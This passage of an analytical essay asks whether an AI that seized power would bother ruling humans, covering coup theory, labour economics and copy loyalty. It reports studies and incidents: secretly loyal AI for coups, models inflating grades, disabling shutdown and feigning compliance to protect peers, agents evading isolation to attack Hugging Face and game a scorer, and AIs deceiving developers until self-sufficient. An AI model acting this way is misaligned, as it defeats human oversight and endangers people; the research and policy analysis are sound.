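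A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also cheap to keep loyal. Let W be the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A supporter who helps a challenger into power has no guarantee of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger eventually picks his coalition at random, the chance of a place is W/S. Ignoring public goods and the danger of plotting, the supporter should stay loyal if

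current reward > (W / S) × reward promised by the challenger

With W at 1,000 and S at a million, the chance is one in a thousand. A supporter paid $10,000 a year should then stay loyal unless the challenger promises more than $10 million a year. But the ruler still has to pay a thousand people, and any of them might risk switching sides.

### An army that can't refuse

Loyal AI could reduce W to the few people who control the AI systems, or to one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running an operation that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, and an AI workforce would remove that constraint.

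*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three main risk factors for the use of AI to seize a government. The first is AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, such as military robots that obey a president even when he breaks the law. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve everyone but is built to serve one person. The third is exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

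80,000 Hours describes how a secretly loyal AI system, by helping to build its successors, could pass its loyalty on to them until some were running weapons or government offices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a plotter could also use a cyber-attack to take control of someone else's automated military, as well as to disable it.

An ordinary coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect each other to do. Each officer wants to be on the winning side, so a few battalions can take a country if they convince the rest of the army that they will win. But the rest of the army can refuse, and officials can stall. The LessWrong post argues that plotters with loyal AI troops and administrators would not need human soldiers and officials to cooperate.

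An army of copies therefore has two opposite effects on the case for ruling people. Let B be the practical benefit of ruling them (mostly labour and taxes), E the ruler's enjoyment of it, and C what he loses through wages, concessions and the danger of revolt. Leaving safety aside, ruling is worthwhile if

B + E > C

Suppose that with a human army B is 30, E is 10 and C is 50. The total benefit of 40 is less than C, so he doesn't bother. With a loyal AI army he no longer needs human labour, so B falls to 0, but C might fall to 5, and his enjoyment alone is now enough. If he got no enjoyment from ruling, it wouldn't be worth it in either case. These numbers are invented, but even with B at 0, ruling is worthwhile to him whenever C is below E. The AI copies therefore make domination pointless for someone who wants subjects only for their labour, but they could make it easy for someone who enjoys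 ruling even mildly.

This ruler would also have less reason to treat his subjects well. 80,000 Hours observes that governments have a selfish interest in happy and healthy citizens, who work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI provided the revenue and the police, that interest would mostly disappear. He might then neglect people or be generous on a whim, and they could do little about it either way.

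Power can be concentrated without open domination. 80,000 Hours imagines a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems come to advise the American government between 2029 and 2035. By the end, its executives could seize control by force but don't need to, because their AI systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned about gradual changes of this sort as well as coups. Most people in the story have lost their power, but it is debatable whether anyone is ruling them against their will, since they believe the policies are good for them. Someone who wanted visible submission would be disappointed by this outcome.

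### Who would want it, and who could stop them

Most people don't want to rule the world. Carlsmith answered a similar objection by arguing that people's circumstances explain much of their restraint, and an AI army would change those circumstances. A takeover would also need only one willing person. Suppose that one person in a thousand would become a dictator if it were easy. The chance that a random group includes at least one such person is about 1 per cent for ten people and 63 per cent for a thousand. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and people who fight their way to the top of companies and governments are not a random sample. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the future could depend on "the whims of those who happened to have dictatorial aspirations".

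Some foragers have norms that suppress differences in rank, which shows that a group can restrain people who try to dominate others. But they would hardly need these norms if nobody wanted to dominate, and a group of neighbours couldn't restrain someone with a robot army.

Institutions could still stop him. 80,000 Hours says coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and it expects people who are powerful today to fight "tooth and nail" to remain so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control will follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

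This demand is reasonable, and loyal AI meets part of it. The LessWrong post lists democracies' protections against coups, including the legitimacy of elected governments, professional norms, and the number of people who can block a decision. These protections all depend on a plotter needing many humans to cooperate. The post suggests requiring several parties to authorise important actions by AI systems, training the systems to put the law above their operators' instructions, and giving different systems different allegiances so that they check each other.

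Rival states and companies with their own AI could resist a plotter even if everyone in the plotter's army obeyed orders. A coup in one country leaves other governments in place, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that seizing one government may fall far short of making all the important decisions in the world. Power might also stay spread out if competition gives many groups equally capable AI.

The main threat to this balance is growth that keeps speeding up. If two countries both double their output every year and one is a year ahead, it will always be twice as rich as the other. But if output doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and rises eightfold in the third, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice as rich, then four times, then eight times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small lead could become a very large one in this way. It is uncertain whether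 growth would speed up that much. If it didn't, a would-be ruler of the world would more likely end up as the dictator of one country.

A person who wants to rule, and uses AI to do it, might not keep power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because they will face AI agents they can't control and growing numbers of citizens with no work and a grievance. The citizens are much less of a threat if the AI agents are loyal, so the argument mostly depends on whether the agents can turn against the regime. A reader who commented on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to do so, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. The AI might then keep the power for itself, and it might not share his interest in having subjects.

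## Whether copies would make human labour worthless

An AI that doesn't care about ruling for its own sake would want human subjects for their work or because it feared them. If human work were worthless to it, much of its reason to rule would disappear. But human work could still have value to the AI even if its copies could do every job better than people. People often hire workers who are worse than they are at everything, and the economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817.

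### A trade with a better worker

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 2 meals. The AI is better at both jobs. But for each meal it makes, it gives up a chip it could have made in the same time, while the person gives up only half a chip. Economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in meals because she gives up less to make one.

Say the AI wants two meals and offers her three-quarters of a chip for each:

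| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| What the person gets for an hour's work | 1 chip | 1.5 chips |
| What two meals cost the AI | 2 chips | 1.5 chips |

Each side ends up half a chip better off, and any price between half a chip and one chip per meal would benefit both. The AI doesn't have to be kind, or to need her for anything it couldn't do itself. This is the best argument that even a vastly superior agent would trade with people, and it holds equally well if the AI could make a million chips or a million meals an hour.

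The AI gains very little, though. It makes 100 chips an hour, so gaining half a chip saves it 18 seconds. If it beat her down to the lowest price she would accept, it would save 36 seconds, and if it took the meals and paid nothing, it would save 72. The AI can gain more from her by force than by trade, which is a reason to rule. But an hour of her time is never worth more than 72 seconds of a copy's. If the AI had to spend longer than that telling her what to cook and stopping her from running away, it would do better to cook for itself.

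For the two to trade, the AI also has to want something the human is relatively good at producing. If it has no use for meals, she is better off cooking for herself than making chips and buying food from it, so they have no reason to trade.

### The dispute over Noah Smith's essay

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known use of this reasoning in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. In his example, a certain amount of computing power (compute) produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor.

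This depends on a shortage of something that AI needs and people don't. Smith's candidate is compute, since human brains don't use any.

Critics point out that an AI, unlike a busy human expert, can run another copy of itself. Suppose five hours with a human doctor are as good as one with the AI. While an hour with the AI costs $2,000, nobody will use it for appointments, and the doctor can earn up to the full $200 an hour. If new data centres bring the AI's price down to $50, nobody will pay her more than $10 an hour, though she still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that we can't infer from comparative advantage how much people will earn or how many jobs there will be.

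Smith replies that no amount of compute would make his argument irrelevant. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society will pay more for the AI's most valuable work, so the AI will remain too valuable to use for its least valuable work. This could happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it. If anyone can add another unit of compute for $50, people will keep adding units until the least valuable use of one is worth about $50.

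*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, adds some practical problems. Many jobs use valuable materials, and less skilled workers get less out of them. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Many tasks would take longer to explain to a person than an AI would need to do them. One reader objected that AIs would be too valuable to use for ordinary jobs because they could be doing things like fusion research instead. That might protect hairdressers, but it wouldn't protect workers whose mistakes ruin expensive materials, such as a batch of silicon.

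Smith himself points out that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people sold them off when cars arrived because they had better uses for the stables and the time spent looking after them. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that the economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he called for limits on data centres. He expects governments to prevent mass starvation. According to the reply to his essay, this is a prediction about politics and no longer has much to do with comparative advantage.

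Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI. He lists the possibility of an AI demanding to own its means of production as a separate worry. A takeover would give the AI that ownership and remove the governments he relies on to ration land and energy.

### Wages when workers are cheap to copy

Factory owners have always been able to buy more machines, but as AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out, they have never been able to manufacture workers. This is already changing for office work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. With efficient open models, the number could be in the billions.

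In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if this continued. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into *bottlenecks*, such as energy production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as live entertainment, which needn't.

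Restrepo shows that people could not keep specialising in some of the bottlenecks while AI handled the rest, as a simple reading of Ricardo suggests. The AI's side of the economy would keep growing while the human side stayed the same size, and the shortage of human-made goods would hold back the whole economy. The AI would then have to start making those goods too.

In the earlier example, a billion copies might want more meals than everyone on Earth could cook. The copies then cook as well, and a meal sells for one chip, which is what a copy gives up to make it. The person now earns two chips an hour, more than before. But this is exactly what it would take to replace her, 72 seconds of a copy's time, and if that time becomes cheaper in terms of land and energy, so does hers. Restrepo's general result is

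wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the worker's job

Wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and carry on as they used to. If they would earn more there than outside, moving them there would raise total output, so a competitive economy must already pay them at least that much. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe Restrepo's paper as a possible formal version of the idea that even an AI as far above us as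 we are above ants would find it useful to trade with us.

There is also evidence that workers can do well while their share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, though nobody could copy a worker in those years.

The no-AGI zone also needs land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if these are limited, but he thinks the damage would be small because AI would help expand the supply. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond in *Discussion* that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. A more basic problem is that people can retreat to a no-AGI zone only if the AI lets them have one, and a hostile AI might not. Ricardo's reasoning shows that both sides do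 better by trading than by being left alone, but it doesn't compare trading with taking the other side's land.

In Restrepo's model, some human jobs might survive because they aren't worth the compute needed to automate them. Fortune (2026) summarised this as most human work not being important enough to replace. This is reassuring if people are still the customers, but an AI with no interest in live music would have no reason to keep musicians.

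### What it takes to keep a person

The person in the example makes meals out of nothing, but a real person needs land to live on, and the AI could use that land for machines.

The 100 watts that a human body runs on come from about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Growing that food takes far more energy. Assume that farmland receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, counting nights and winters, and that a good farm turns 0.2 per cent of this into food that someone eats. Then

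sunlight needed = 100 W / 0.002 = 50,000 W

land needed = 50,000 W / 200 W per m² = 250 m²

Solar panels that turn 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity would produce 10,000 watts from the same field. If a copy of the AI and the machinery it controls use 1,000 watts, the field can feed one person or run ten copies. The ten copies can work day and night, or 240 hours a day in total, while the person works perhaps eight. She would have to get 30 times as much done in an hour as a copy does for feeding her to be as productive a use of the field.

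In the earlier example, she cooks one-fiftieth as fast as a copy. Trading with her for an eight-hour day saves the AI at most 8 × 36 seconds, or just under five minutes, of a copy's time. Taking her field gives it 240 hours of a copy's time, 3,000 times as much. Forcing her to work for nothing would at most double the saving from trade, and the AI would still have to feed her.

These rough figures make the copies look better than they are by leaving out the energy needed to build the panels and machines. They do the same for the person by leaving out housing, heating, childhood and old age. But even if a copy used ten times as much power, the person would still have to work three times as fast as the copy.

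The field isn't valuable to the AI at first, because solar panels also work in deserts. On the same assumptions, the Sahara alone would supply about 18 times as much power as the world uses now. An AI would have reason to take farmland only after filling the easier places, or if it wanted the land for something else. But an AI that keeps copying itself will eventually fill those places.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument with a standard formula for output:

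Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AIs together), K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. If labour and capital both grow k-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage (the extra output from one more worker) is multiplied by k⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase roughly halves wages, and a millionfold increase cuts them to about a quarter.

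Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, but he expects physical limits to stop the improvements eventually. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year, it would be about 10¹²⁹ times higher after 30,000 years, a multiple far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He gives a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

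When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors' labour becomes more valuable. Copies remove this protection if they can live on less energy than people, because they can keep working at a wage that would starve a person.

Low wages needn't mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that full automation will make most people much better off even if wages collapse, since people can also live on investments and other income. (They wrote this for their company, Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation.) But after a takeover, the AI would decide whether to enforce people's ownership of those investments.

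Yudkowsky and Soares put the pessimistic view most strongly in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the supplement to their book. They say that "happy, healthy, free people" are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, for example, a human helping an AI now makes it play worse. They also argue that an AI could get more variety by designing many kinds of AI minds, in reply to people who think it would value our different point of view.

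Their claim doesn't refute Smith on its own, because the human doctor in his example isn't the most efficient one either. She keeps her job because the better doctor is busy. The claim becomes much stronger once the AI can turn the resources that support her into more doctors. But it then also counts against enslaving people, since unhappy, unfree people wouldn't be the most efficient workers either. An AI that only wanted work done would have a reason to displace people rather than enslave them.

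### While the AI still needs people

An AI can't use a field to support ten more AI workers until it can make solar panels, chips and robots without human help. Before then, taking the field would gain it little, and killing the people who run its power stations would shut it down.

An AI might be able to defeat humanity before it could replace an electrician, because the two require different abilities. It might shut down governments with cyber-attacks or win people over by persuasion while it still had no robots that could repair a power line. Fighting also mostly means breaking things, which is easier than keeping them running.

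Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as a yardstick for AI progress, and thinks AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, discuss how far away it is. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written a lot about robots. They disagree about nearly all of it:

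| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could do without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10 per cent within 20 years; median 50 years; perhaps never |
| What mainly holds back humanoid robots | Probably their software | Hands, reliability and repair costs, as well as software |
| People needed when robots do most of the work | Perhaps thousands | Probably tens of millions |

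Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but aren't yet very useful. Cotra puts production at thousands or tens of thousands. Lee says robots can dance but have trouble picking something up without crushing it, because they lack the fine sense of touch in a human hand. He says a prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. In many factories, a simpler machine does 90 per cent of a task and a person puts the box of parts next to it.

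Lee's main evidence is how slowly robots have spread in the past. When he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Chip factories may be even harder to automate. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error.

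The delay depends on cost as well as on ability. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which estimates that humans would remain cheaper for some of those jobs for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. These figures measure different things, and the second does not cover robot parts such as motors and hands. If the cost of thinking falls much faster than the cost of robots, an AI could have millions of brilliant engineers and still need people for physical work.

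Human labour could become very valuable in these conditions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, models several paths to 2030. In the most extreme one, wages for cognitive work end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages for other work grow faster than they otherwise would. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks further ahead and supposes that people remain necessary for some essential physical task. It uses the formula

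output = technology × (cognitive work)¹⁻ᵝ × (physical work)ᵝ

In a competitive economy, people's share of all income then settles at β, no matter how many copies do the thinking. If β were 0.3, people would earn 30 per cent of all income. An AI that had seized power would have an obvious reason to pay them less.

The strongest economic motive for an AI to rule people is that it would need their labour until robots could replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come first, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. Cotra imagines workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

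But ruling people is a risky way to get skilled work out of them. A technician in a chip factory could ruin a batch by changing one setting, and an AI that lacked her knowledge might not be able to tell whether she had done it on purpose. The AI would therefore find it hardest to coerce the people whose skills it needed most. Forced labour would be easier once the AI knew the job well enough to give every instruction itself.

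Deception might work better than force or wages. Companies already want to build more chips, power stations and robots, so an AI that seemed harmless could let them carry on until it no longer needed their help. If it expected its developers to replace it before then, it would have more reason to take over early and rule the workers it still depended on.

The AI also wouldn't need to rule everyone. If Lee is right that it would need tens of millions of people, 50 million would be fewer than one in 150 of those now alive. These workers would need farmers and doctors, and eventually children to take over their jobs, so the real number would be higher. But needing workers would give the AI no reason to rule, or even keep alive, the people whose work it could do without.

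If Cotra is right, this period could last a few years or not happen at all, whereas on Lee's timeline it could last for decades. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labour remains valuable until machines take over the last task, and then wages collapse. A ruling AI's need for its subjects could disappear just as suddenly. Workers who saw this coming would have a reason to delay the last robots, and the AI would have a reason to hide how close it was to finishing them.

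## Whether an army of copies would stay loyal

Even if copies could do every human job, they would be little use to an AI that couldn't trust them. It would have replaced human subjects, who are weak and easy to watch, with servants as clever as itself. How far it could trust them depends first on what it wants, because copies would work together towards some goals but become rivals over others.

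### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Suppose an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. An exact copy wants the same thing, and neither minds who makes the clips. If the copy could run a factory better, the original would have a reason to hand the factory over. Now suppose the AI's goal is "I make as many paperclips as possible." The copy's goal has the same wording, but "I" refers to the copy, and any steel one of them uses is unavailable to the other.

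In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI will probably have goals about itself by default, so copying it would create a competitor. He points out that training has to reward an AI for what it does itself, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them. His conclusion is plausible but not certain, since an AI rewarded for finishing tasks might come to want them finished no matter who does it.

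The wish to rule is a much clearer case:

| Goal of the original | What an exact copy wants | How they get on |
|---|---|---|
| There should be more paperclips | More paperclips | As colleagues |
| I should make more paperclips | To make them itself | As competitors for steel |
| I should rule | To rule | As rivals for one throne |
| The mind on this particular computer should rule | That mind to rule | As master and loyal servant |

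The last goal would solve the problem, but it is an odd thing to want. Someone who loves power wants it for himself and doesn't care which computer he is running on. An exact copy of him would therefore also want power for itself, and it would know everything the original had planned before the copying, including how to deal with disloyal copies.

A cyborg that could copy its whole mind would have great trouble keeping the copies loyal, because so many human ambitions are about oneself. It would start with the advantages of owning the computers and being able to switch the copies off. But people now have the same advantages over AI, and the copies would have the same reasons as an AI to get rid of those advantages.

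A thousand identical copies that each wanted to rule could draw lots instead of fighting, and each might prefer one chance in a thousand of ruling to a war among equals. After the draw, though, the 999 losers would have a reason to break the deal.

### A copy altered to obey

The original could instead alter its copies so they wanted it to rule. It would then face the problem people face with AI, which is how to build a capable mind that wants what its maker wants.

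The standard case for AI risk rests on orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. Salib argues that all three apply equally when the maker is an AI. Suppose a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system may take apart its maker's hardware for the steel, and will resist if the maker tries to turn it off.

Giving the new system the same training target might not help either, because it could still come to want something else, as the agent that hoarded keys did. Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paperclips but came to love bending metal. It trains a successor on the same target, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to love casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI sees this as a disaster because casting uses up metal that could have been bent. The first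 AI can't write its love of bending into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody, including the AI, knows how to read.

Critics asked whether an AI would be any safer if it changed itself instead of creating a separate successor. Salib replied on the Alignment Forum that it would run the same risk, because if the changed AI had different goals, it would want to keep them.

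He concludes that an AI able to improve itself would often choose not to. He thinks that seeing this danger is easier than self-improvement, and that self-improvement is easier than passing on one's goals reliably. If AI systems gain these abilities in that order, they will understand the risk before they can take it, and will wait until they can improve themselves safely. He predicts that progress will level off for a while at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". They may well not, because a developer can train a stronger model whatever the current one prefers.

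Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of their book's supplement, they say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. They also suggest that an AI might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. This would remove Salib's main obstacle, but the AI couldn't safely rely on this solution until it had worked it out.

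For an army, the more important reply is that the original doesn't need to improve anything. Exact copies require no new training, so copying itself can't introduce new goals. Salib accepts that the copies would start with identical goals, but argues that goals about oneself would still set them against each other, and that large groups, such as companies and governments, often do things their members don't want. The first point applies only if the copies have goals about themselves. The second applies even to copies that care only about paperclips, but bad organisation wouldn't necessarily make them disloyal.

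His argument is therefore strongest against the megalomaniac, who can't use exact copies and can't safely alter them. An AI with a goal about the world could trust exact copies, so the argument is weakest there, but such an AI has no wish to rule for the sake of ruling.

### How copies could drift apart

Two copies are identical only when they start. If one spends a year running a mine while another commands soldiers, they will have different memories, information and colleagues to please. The copy running the mine might honestly come to believe that their shared goal needs more mining.

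Memories alone needn't change what a copy ultimately wants. If a copy stores its experience as notes, the original can restore a clean copy by wiping them. But if copies learn their jobs through further training, each job rewards different habits, and the copies may come to love different things, such as bending or casting. The original could prevent this by forbidding such training or replacing the copies every week, but then the army would never get better at its work.

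### One defector in a thousand

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning against it in a given year. If the copies turn independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The chance that at least one copy turns traitor rises to more than 99 per cent over five years. The original should therefore expect traitors, but only about one a year, with 999 loyal copies to deal with it. A traitor that escaped and copied itself would be a bigger problem.

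Copies of one mind are unlikely to be independent. If a certain argument, message or situation would turn one of them, it would probably turn any other that came across it. In the extreme case they all turn or none does. A mixed case is also possible, in which half of each copy's risk comes from a flaw that turns them all at once and half from its own circumstances:

| How the copies' choices are linked | Chance that at least one turns | Chance that all 1,000 turn |
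|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Practically zero |
| Half the risk shared | 39% | 0.05% |
| Fully linked | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each copy's risk of turning traitor is about the same in every row, and so is the average number of traitors. When the copies are identical, a mutiny is much rarer, but the AI can't survive one. An AI that feared this might mix several designs in its army and accept more frequent small revolts.

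It might also want some human guards, since people wouldn't share the copies' flaw. This would be a reason to keep people around, but a weak reason to rule them by force. A guard would need enough power to stop the copies, and an unwilling guard might use that power to help them instead.

### Cooperation without loyalty

Copies that care only about themselves might still cooperate if they expect each other to reason alike. Suppose two copies each control a factory and must decide at the same moment whether to raid the other's. If neither raids, each gets 3. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, the raider gets 5 and the victim gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each copy gets more by raiding whatever the other does, but both get less if both raid than if neither does.

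Now suppose each copy thinks there is a chance b that the other will make the same choice as it does, and that otherwise the other will raid. Leaving the other factory alone is then worth 3b, while raiding is worth 1, because the other copy raids in either case. Peace is the better choice if

3b > 1

so a one-in-three chance of a match is the tipping point. This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which treats your own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Causal decision theory rejects it, because your choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice, and recommends raiding even against an exact copy.

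Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models handle such cases. They put nine models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, told each one how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected (the equivalent of raiding) essentially every time. When they did, the results varied a lot:

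| Models | What they did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation at between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then dropped back to never |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
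| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The models that cooperated did so mostly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model search their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important in every scenario, while concern for the two players' total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. Such cooperation would last only as long as the copies expected to choose alike, so it could end if they became less similar, even if no copy's goals had changed.

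Models are also easily misled about how similar another model is to them. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it very similar to themselves. A rival might therefore pass itself off as a copy. However, Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models take a more favourable view of evidential decision theory, so copies of stronger models might find it easier to cooperate.

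Two players are not an army, and cooperation became much harder to get in a game with more than two. A theorem in the paper suggests why. Suppose n players each assume that any other player will change strategy along with them with probability b. If they settle on a strategy from which none of them wants to depart, then

shortfall ≤ R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

The shortfall is how much worse off each player is than if all had adopted the best common strategy, and R is the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. With b at 99.9 per cent, each of two copies can lose at most 0.1 per cent of R, but each of a thousand copies can lose up to 63 per cent. These are worst cases, and Kundu and colleagues show that players avoid the loss in games that meet a further condition.

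All of this assumes that the players are in the same position. A ruler and its servant are in different positions, so the servant can't reason that if it obeys, the ruler will obey too.

### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied whether a model would protect another AI agent, which is closer to loyalty. They gave the model an ordinary office task that would decide the other agent's fate, such as grading its work when a low grade would lead to its shutdown, or clearing a server that held its files. The model also learned how well the two had worked together before. The prompt didn't mention protecting the other agent, according to Dawn Song, who led the research, in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

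All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent, by inflating its grade, disabling the shutdown, pretending to comply or moving its files to safety. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also did it for agents they recognised as uncooperative. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another agent was present.

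A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, ran five of the models 50 times in each condition. In most scenarios, it confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more, although some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a low grade. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI.

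This counts against the idea that AIs favour their own kind. *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the original result. Models may have absorbed human loyalty from their training text, or their training to avoid harm may have led them to treat deleting an AI as harmful. Either explanation is consistent with models treating humans and AIs equally. The experiments described the other agent as a colleague, not as a copy of the model, so they don't directly measure loyalty between copies.

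If real copies behaved like this, a copy might refuse or lie when the original ordered it to delete another copy. The same reluctance might protect humans from an army that had orders to harm them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

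METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what outside investigators found when OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one research model, which OpenAI says it didn't intend for production, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore the best evidence so far of what a large group of near-identical agents does when nobody is directing it.

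Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't do what the test required. They looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. METR concluded that this was the main motive for the attack. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, and warns that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so these counts are rough and perhaps make the agents look better than they were.

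The agents cooperated well. They shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and METR didn't notice any of them leaving the common work to others. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left. Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would teach the group something. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective," but then tried to delay its experiment by two hours.

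These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Organisers looked for volunteers that had little time left, and several volunteers believed they would fail anyway. Another agent planned a similar experiment but dropped it after deciding that it put the agent's own task at too much risk. Still, the willingness to help counts against Salib's expectation that agents rewarded for their own work will treat each other as competitors. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they helped.

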